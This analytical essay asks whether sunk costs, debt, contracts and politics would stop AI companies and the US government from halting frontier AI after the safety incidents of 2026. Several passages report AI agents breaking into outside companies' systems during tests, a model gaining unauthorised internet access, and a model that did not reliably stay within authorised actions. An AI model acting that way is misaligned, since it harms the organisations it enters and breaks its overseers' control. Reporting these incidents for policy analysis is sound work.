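Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash and has leased equipment for five years at $12 billion a year, or $60 billion in total. It normally earns $15 billion a year after its other costs. A one-year ban on its products cuts that to nothing, leaving the company $2 billion short of that year's payment. If a missed payment makes the whole lease due at once, the lenders can demand $60 billion, and the $2 billion shortage would bankrupt the company.

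Reuters reports in *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* that certain defaults could make a substantial part of Anthropic's lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of Broadcom's financing to cover them. The interest rate on that financing is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A halt that reduced sales could therefore make borrowing more expensive when the company needed to borrow.

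Companies with more debt are less able to withstand a halt. By late November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18% on 2031 bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, so new borrowing would have been extremely expensive. In late October, it cost about $84,000 a year to insure $10 million of Alphabet's debt against default, compared with about $267,000 for SpaceX. Alphabet could probably survive a halt that would bankrupt CoreWeave. Owners who face bankruptcy may also take big risks to save the company, in this case by releasing a dangerous model.

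Debt can make halting construction more attractive, though. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, so building less would reduce what they had to borrow. Lenders and suppliers can also force a halt by refusing to provide more money, as Congress did with the Super Collider. Nvidia, which had backed loans for its customers' data centres, said in November that it would be "disciplined and selective" about such support. But lenders refuse new loans to avoid losing money, so they would have no financial reason to stop a profitable model that endangered other people.

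## What AI companies halted in 2026 after safety warnings

Most of the safety warnings AI companies received in 2026 came from incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some work, either after an incident or as a precaution.

| Company | What it halted | For how long |
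|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | One stage of training for its latest models | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Some security tests and riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most eleven days, until October 1 |
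| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended, from late September |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced November 30 |

There are no reports that any of these halts stopped a company from selling its existing models or building data centres.

### OpenAI in August

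In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's written safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

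Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted them one at a time as it judged each one safe. On August 7 it slowed its work on Astra, and a White House official told reporters that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer.

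OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the break-in (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But the first restrictions came immediately after the break-in, so it had some effect.

Product work, most deployment and most research continued during OpenAI's pause, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, and tbreak notes that the pause did not affect the data centres in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI runs models for users. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had also resumed some smaller training by August 26.

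OpenAI wanted the smaller runs to show how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked before it began the largest one. This is a sensible use of option value, like paying for a battery test before paying for the production line. The company restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

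OpenAI didn't publish the total cost of this. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal. The safeguards may end up costing more than the two-week pause, because OpenAI will have to pay for the monitoring as long as it continues.

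### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped the training run, and by September 25 it had said that it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (The Press Trust of India took the date of the incident from OpenAI's own report. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.)

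OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and publicly explained why on October 23. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said it had tightened its security, blocked internet access, and set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments so that it could fix the flaws they found.

The day before, two outside groups had reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. The groups were METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI decided for itself that its training was safe to resume, whereas at Shoreham a federal agency decided whether the reactor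 was safe to run. Outsiders could not yet confirm that OpenAI was right.

During the pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to September 28 and attributes it to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. KTVU's November 30 chronology of the year's incidents does not mention a later release.

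Withholding a trained model is better evidence of willingness to halt than pausing a training run. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra, so it gave up income by withholding the model. However, customers might have avoided a model that did things they hadn't authorised, in which case withholding it also made commercial sense. OpenAI could still sell the earlier version, and could train the new one further and release it later.

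### Anthropic's tests, training and releases

The longest halt in the table delayed a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay about Anthropic, the company held Mythos back from February to June and in April called it too dangerous for the public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That would be a serious loss, but the estimate is his own.

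In the summer, Anthropic found that its models had entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation during security tests. It then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises, as The Indian Express (2026) reports from the company's prospectus. In an August 31 post, Anthropic said the training pause had lasted several weeks. It blamed the unauthorised access on a mistake in setting up the tests and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. The company's revenue still rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion.

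Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus, filed on October 26, that it had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) of a new model by more than a month to better protect it against theft. Amodei gave more detail in an essay on November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei wrote that pretraining would start in January instead of November so that Anthropic could improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He added that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

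Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's research partly supports him. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the new pace, six weeks brings about as much improvement on those tasks as twelve weeks did a year earlier, with a range of eight to eighteen weeks.

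It is harder to tell how much work the delay stopped. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that only the company decides when the delay ends.

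Anthropic moved technical staff to security and alignment work and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

The essay announced two other restrictions. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research falls into those categories. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

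Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Tech Trenches describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. The company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

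Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy them. But there is no sign that investors punished the company for the delay.

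### Meta and Google

Much less information is available about Meta. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test, but it isn't clear whether that incident caused the delay. Meta kept investing, and in October it raised the lower end of its spending forecast.

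Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, and KTVU's chronology lists no halt in response. The companies that announced pauses may therefore not be typical of AI companies. Any company that stopped a training run without announcing it would also be missing from the record.

### What Anthropic told investors about pausing

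Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before selling shares, according to Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). We can therefore infer little from the warnings about what the company would do if one of these risks became real.

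Anthropic told investors that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. It also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic described the training delay as a business risk, but five weeks later Amodei's essay described it as a higher standard of safety.

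Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will not slow down unilaterally (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He concludes that it will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but wants every other measure to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks it plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the core of its business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. If he is right, a safety halt would interrupt the work that investors have funded.

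A prospectus warns buyers about financial risks, so it is a poor place to look for promises of sacrifice. Anthropic did more on its own than Mowshowitz's reading suggests, since the 14-day wait and the hold on releases do not depend on what its rivals do. But Amodei wants the law to impose the expensive measure, a wait of several months, on everybody.

In June, Anthropic had explained why it was reluctant to pause alone, writing that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. It added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Its own training delay does not meet this standard, because the company alone decides whether its security and alignment are good enough. In February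 it had withdrawn a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them.

In the November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this last point. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes it nor how he would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious gap, because LILCO's managers also believed that they would get their licence, and they kept spending on Shoreham and fighting for the licence for years after the county had withdrawn.

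Anthropic's shareholders would have difficulty preventing a halt that its founders wanted. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects. Its managers are therefore freer to halt than most companies' managers, but they aren't required to do so.

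### Willing to halt, or willing when it is cheap?

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted training for safety reasons while they were committed to, or negotiating, some of the largest computing contracts ever. Anthropic's training delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. On the day Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published his essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, but they did not say what evidence would make them stop.

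The training halts were cheap, though, compared with a longer or wider halt. Each lasted days or weeks, and the company could use its chips for other work in the meantime. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week, so halting all its sales for six weeks would have cost nearly $8 billion. Leaving all its computing idle for six weeks would have wasted about $8 billion, based on the bills due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic had enough cash and credit to afford either, but no company has tried a halt of that kind.

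The halts also did not reduce investment. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus seen by Reuters included a $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft. In the public version, which disclosed the training delay, the minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion. The company's total commitments rose again in November, after it had decided on the delay.

The companies are therefore willing to accept short delays, but this is weak evidence about whether past spending would bias them against a larger halt. The sunk-cost effect should be strongest when stopping means admitting that the money is lost, as it did for Concorde and Shoreham. A company that starts a training run six weeks late keeps its chips and staff and still expects to finish the model. Only the withheld releases put finished work at risk, and even then the companies could hope to sell an improved version.

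Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test if its safety work is behind schedule. Extending the delay would cost much more if OpenAI had released a stronger model by then. The Indian Express reports that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them could quickly switch to another provider.

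## Why governments might continue or halt AI development

Only governments can impose the industry-wide waiting period that Amodei wants. The US government has spent far less on AI data centres than private companies have, and no treaty like the one that held Britain to Concorde obliges it to continue. But private investment can make a government reluctant to halt the industry's development, because growth, share prices, loans, jobs and tax revenue come to depend on that investment. For each of these, it matters whether past spending itself influences the government's choice or only changes what the government expects to gain by continuing.

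### How much the US economy depends on AI

American data centres and the equipment inside them cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026). They add much less than that to GDP because it measures only what the country produces. If a company buys $100 million of imported chips, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so GDP doesn't change.

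Furman took the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, which also accounts for higher interest rates, he estimated that GDP was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the rise in AI share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend, raised the estimate to about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

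Other economists estimate AI's contribution to growth in a single quarter or year. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives an estimate from Federal Reserve economists, CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) gives one from the consultancy Capital Economics, and CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) gives a forecast from Goldman Sachs.

| Estimate by | Period | Contribution of AI investment |
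|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | 2025 | 0.3 points of growth |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points of 2.1% annualised growth, after imports |
| Furman | Mid-2024 to September 2026 | GDP 0.3% higher in all |
| Goldman Sachs | 2027 (forecast) | 0.2 points of growth, or 0.6 if semiconductor investment counts |

(CBS News also attributes to Federal Reserve researchers a figure of 20% of GDP, which can only be a share of growth.)

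Estimates of AI's effect on American growth differ widely when they count only the investment or only the imports that come with it. Furman calculated that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% without investment in data centres and information technology, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. His calculation removed the investment but not the imports. Kommersant's Russian report *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes the opposite mistake, concluding that AI is holding back American growth because equipment imports took about 1.5 points off the third-quarter figure. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment and imports for the same quarter and found that they were about equal.

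Economic growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. Suppose a country spends $300 billion on data centres in one year and $400 billion in each of the next two, all of it on domestic goods. The spending raises demand by $100 billion in the second year and by nothing in the third. If construction stops in the fourth year, demand falls by $400 billion. A finance minister might therefore become more reluctant to stop construction as it grows, even without sunk-cost bias, because stopping would reduce demand by more.

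The growth the United States would lose if the AI boom ended looks manageable. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far from a recession. He warns that this estimate comes from only one model. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics is more pessimistic about shares, and estimates that a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would lower growth by about one point. The Federal Reserve could offset some of the loss by cutting interest rates. The boom began when the economy was already near full employment, so it pushed up rates and discouraged other investment, such as housing, which lower rates could revive.

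These estimates assume that data-centre construction stops. If only frontier training halted, much of the construction would remain useful for inference, though the halt could still hurt share prices.

### Lenders, workers and taxpayers

Pension funds own shares in the largest technology companies, and banks and bond investors have lent money for data centres. One developer, SB Energy, which is backed by OpenAI and Nvidia, has yet to complete a data centre but needs $174 billion to meet its contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). The European Central Bank has warned that AI debt is opaque and that companies in the supply chain own parts of one another, as AFP reported in The Standard (2026). A government that can't tell which banks would fail if it halted the industry has a reason to hesitate.

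The loans to AI developers have already been made, but any bank failures caused by a halt would be in the future, so a careful government should count them. It could also halt development and compensate the banks. If a halt would leave banks with $120 billion of unpaid loans, and continuing has an expected external cost of $500 billion, the government could repay the banks in full and still leave the public $380 billion better off, before counting the benefits of AI that the halt would delay. However, banks that expect a rescue would lend more freely to risky projects.

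Jobs depend on future spending too. Furman's 0.3 points of unemployment equals roughly half a million people, who would lose their wages if the work stopped. Tax revenue is a weaker reason to continue where states have given it up to attract data centres, because they would lose less if one closed. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Good Jobs First research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

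### What companies would pay to prevent a halt

Past investment affects politics most directly by creating owners with a lot to lose. In the earlier example of an industry-wide sale, the chips and servers that the four largest hyperscalers buy in 2026 would, a year later, be on their books at about $400 billion but sell for about $80 billion. Lobbying that made a halt leading to such a sale just one percentage point less likely would be worth about $3.2 billion to them. Even without sunk-cost bias, the owners would have reason to fight a halt to protect their future income, and politicians who want their support would have reason to oppose it too.

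Companies and their allies spent heavily on the November midterms. The campaign group Data Center Resistance, an interested party, claims that they outspent local opponents of data centres by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, a record for one donor in one election cycle, though he has many political aims besides AI. The industry still lost nearly every local vote, so its money has limited influence, at least when voters decide directly.

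### Rivalry with China

On September 26, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The voluntary accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

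Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, telling other leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his term for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

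Trump usually argues that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. American companies' past investment helped to win the country's lead, but the argument for protecting it depends on the lead's future value.

The strength of the argument depends partly on the size of the American lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If the lead in models were as long, a training halt of a few months would do the United States little harm. But China may be much closer in models than in chips. Bessent also said American companies needed to stay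 ahead to defend against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Rivalry is also a poor argument against a joint halt, because neither the United States nor China would fall behind if both stopped. Trump could reasonably doubt that China would keep such an agreement, since training runs are easy to hide. But he rejected all international regulation, without saying he would accept rules if inspectors could check compliance. Fear of China therefore can't be his whole reason, unless he believes such checks are impossible.

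The two governments have agreed on narrower measures. In September they decided to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The incident channel could give both governments earlier evidence of danger, but it commits neither of them to halt anything. The rivalry also continued. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips.

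### Prestige and earlier sacrifices

Prestige is closer to a sunk cost, because leaders often take pride in what their country has already achieved. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". A leader may value that position for its future benefits, such as allies and customers, but he may also have staked his own reputation on it. According to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", so supporting a halt would mean admitting that he had been wrong. Opposing a halt to avoid that admission would be self-justification rather than a sunk-cost effect.

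Someone making a sunk-cost argument would say that the country had given up too much for AI to stop now. Americans have made sacrifices for it, including higher electricity bills and lost tax revenue. But in the remarks above, Trump appealed to the benefits of AI and to the country's lead, and did not mention past spending. As with the ministers who argued for Concorde, this is only weak evidence that past spending didn't influence him.

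In Texas, past sacrifices became an argument for stopping. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there in November, had called for an end to the sales tax exemption. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed politicians "giving billions to data centers" while closing schools for lack of money. The sunk-cost effect predicts that people will keep paying to make an earlier sacrifice worthwhile, but these voters were not doing so. However, their sacrifice was involuntary, and the effect may be weaker in people who never chose to invest.

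### The vote against data centres

More than 1,000 American communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other limits on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Times research reported by Hindustan Times. The research company RegLayer counted at least 47 large data-centre projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had blocked. Executives say utility regulators have also refused to connect some sites to the grid unless they supply their own power. Some of these projects would not have gone ahead anyway, since analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned capacity credible.

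On November 3, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures and at least 33 municipalities that voted to keep data centres out. Fox 2 Detroit cites a count of 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The trackers apparently include different measures, but they agree that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than 1,000 residents. One Kansas measure bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years unless the public votes to reverse it.

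The same elections gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate. In Texas, the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium on data-centre building. She and other newly elected officials had no part in approving the existing projects, so they have less reason to defend them than their predecessors did.

Analysts expect these results to slow construction but not stop it. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives predicted at least 10% of the 800–1,000 planned AI data centres would not be built, but that spending would still pass $1 trillion in 2027. Goldman Sachs saw only limited risks to investment. Companies may also build elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was now considering whether it needed to build outside the United States. Suffolk County, by contrast,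 could delay the Shoreham reactor for years because it couldn't be moved.

### Opposing a data centre is not the same as halting AI

Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters mainly complained about electricity bills, local control and the speed of building. In an Ohio poll, 55% of adults opposed data-centre construction in their communities, and the professor who presented the poll attributed the opposition to bills and grid reliability. Mother Jones cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But that figure combines the two, so it can't show how many were worried about AI itself.

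The two concerns lead to different demands.

| What happens | Would it satisfy someone worried about bills? | Would it satisfy someone worried about dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre brings its own power plant | Mostly | No |
| The company builds it in another country | Yes | No |
| Developers halt frontier training but keep building for inference | No | Largely |

Some people hold both views, and a politician could try to unite them. But while towns can refuse a building, only a national government can halt frontier training across an industry. Democrats could pass such a law in the new Congress, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democratic candidates also campaigned mainly on data centres and household costs, so their victory is not a mandate for a training halt.

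Fewer data centres could still slow AI development indirectly. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) argue that scarcer computing would make training ever larger models more expensive, and that developers would turn to serving customers instead. That is possible, but a developer that still feared its rivals might cut sales before it cut training. Scarcity would also slow safe and dangerous models alike, so it is a poor substitute for a halt triggered by evidence of danger.

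## Telling sunk-cost bias from rational continuation after a warning

Suppose an AI company's own testers report that its next model might cause a catastrophe, and the company trains and releases the model anyway. What the company had already spent might explain the decision, as many people would say, but so could at least seven other things: expected profit, fear of a rival, contracts, the value of learning more, managers' careers, the fact that the harm would fall on other people, and an honest belief that the testers are wrong.

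More than one of these explanations can be true. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, separated theories meant to replace self-justification from theories meant to add to it. He found little evidence that any replacement explained escalation better, and expected that adding other theories to self-justification would explain it more completely. More than one explanation probably applies to AI companies too, so it matters which ones are strong enough to change a decision on their own.

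### The case for sunk-cost bias

The best evidence that sunk costs influence large companies comes from mergers. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, studied American companies that bought other businesses with their own shares. In many of these deals, the buyer promises a fixed number of shares, so the dollar price can change after both sides sign. If the buyer promises 10 million shares at $10 each and a rising stock market lifts them to $11 before the deal closes, the business costs $110 million instead of $100 million. The buyer had already committed, so the extra $10 million is unrelated to how much it wanted the business.

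Guenzel compared businesses that chance had made cheaper to buy with ones it had made more expensive (the 25th and 75th percentiles). Buyers later sold the more expensive ones at a rate 8–9% lower. A rising market might have affected these sales other than through the purchase price, so he also looked at deals in which the buyer had promised a fixed number of dollars. Market movements couldn't change the price of those deals, and didn't predict whether buyers later sold the businesses.

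The effect is real but small. Among businesses that happened by chance to cost their buyers more and were eventually sold, Guenzel estimated that the extra cost delayed the sale by 87 days on average, and by 38 days or less in half the cases. A five-week delay hardly matters to a conglomerate selling a subsidiary, but an AI company could make an entire release decision in that time. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow its work on the model.

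Guenzel found a larger effect in companies that could raise money easily (13%) than in those that couldn't (6%). It was also larger in the smallest quarter of companies (16%) than in the largest quarter (8%), though these groups contained few chief executives. The leading AI developers are large and, in 2026, most could raise money easily, so the effect in these companies may be somewhere in between. Nobody has measured the effect in decisions about a danger to the public.

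### Seven other reasons to continue

A company may simply expect the new model to be profitable. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). If that is right, a company that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued could expect to lose much of its income within a year.

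Rivals also make even a short halt risky. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. If a company halted development for four months, its customers might be able to get an equally good model for free. There is also a safety argument against halting, since a careful company that halts could leave the lead to a careless one.

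Contracts reduce what a company saves by stopping. Anthropic must pay for most of its computing even if it doesn't use it, so a long halt in sales could make the company default.

Some dangers may also show up only in use, which gives continuing option value. Anthropic said in the draft that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that it may not discover them until after a release and a serious incident. A release to a few trusted customers might reveal something that laboratory tests miss. This argument supports a small release much better than a general one, which exposes far more people to the danger the company is trying to learn about.

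Managers may continue a project after a warning to protect their careers, because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted a lot of money. Or the company may continue because it has counted every cost correctly and found that most of the harm would fall on other people.

Finally, the company's leaders may believe that the warning is wrong, or that it applies to a different model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Dario Amodei called for slower development. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company explained that his call rested largely on the expectation that developers could soon train models able to automate AI research completely. People who believe the danger begins with those models can keep releasing today's models without contradicting themselves.

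### When the company gains and the world loses

Even if a company believes the warning and has no bias, it may continue simply because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a new model would earn a company $100 billion and finishing it would cost another $40 billion. The unfinished model has no salvage value. Testers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. A catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $1 trillion, and do $100 trillion of damage in total, roughly a year of the world's economic output.

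| Billions of dollars | Company | World |
|---|---|---|
| Future gain | +100 | +100 |
| Avoidable cost | −40 | −40 |
| Expected loss from a 1% chance of catastrophe | −10 | −1,000 |
| Total | +50 | −940 |

The table does not include past spending. The company would expect to gain $50 billion whether it had already spent $1 billion or $500 billion, so a course on the sunk-cost fallacy would give it no reason to change its decision.

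The world's column counts the company's profit as the only benefit. Customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it, so the real benefit would be larger. For the world to break even, other people would have to gain another $940 billion. That is a lot for a single model, though someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might find it plausible.

The result also depends on the 1%, and people disagree about that figure more than any other.

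| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected result | World's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +59.9 | +50 |
| 0.06% | +59.4 | 0 |
| 1% | +50 | −940 |
| 6% | 0 | −5,940 |
| 10% | −40 | −9,940 |

Below 0.06%, continuing is good for both the company's shareholders and the world. Between 0.06% and 6%, it is good for the shareholders but bad for the world. Above 6%, it is bad for both. A company that continued at those odds would probably be suffering from sunk-cost bias, protecting its managers or disbelieving the estimate.

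Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade above 10%. His estimate covers all AI, so the risk from one company's next model would be only part of it and could easily fall between 0.06% and 6%.

Investors can't close this gap, because shares can't lose more than their whole value. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined how lawyers might word a warning to shareholders that the company's products could bring down civilisation. In the example, a 1% chance of civilisation collapsing should lower the company's value by 1%, the same as a 1% chance of ordinary bankruptcy.

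Companies bear some of the cost of other companies' accidents. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, as KSAT reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The decision-makers would also die in the worst catastrophes, so they may care about more than the company's $1,000 billion. This makes the external-cost explanation less convincing for human extinction than for a disaster that mostly affects strangers.

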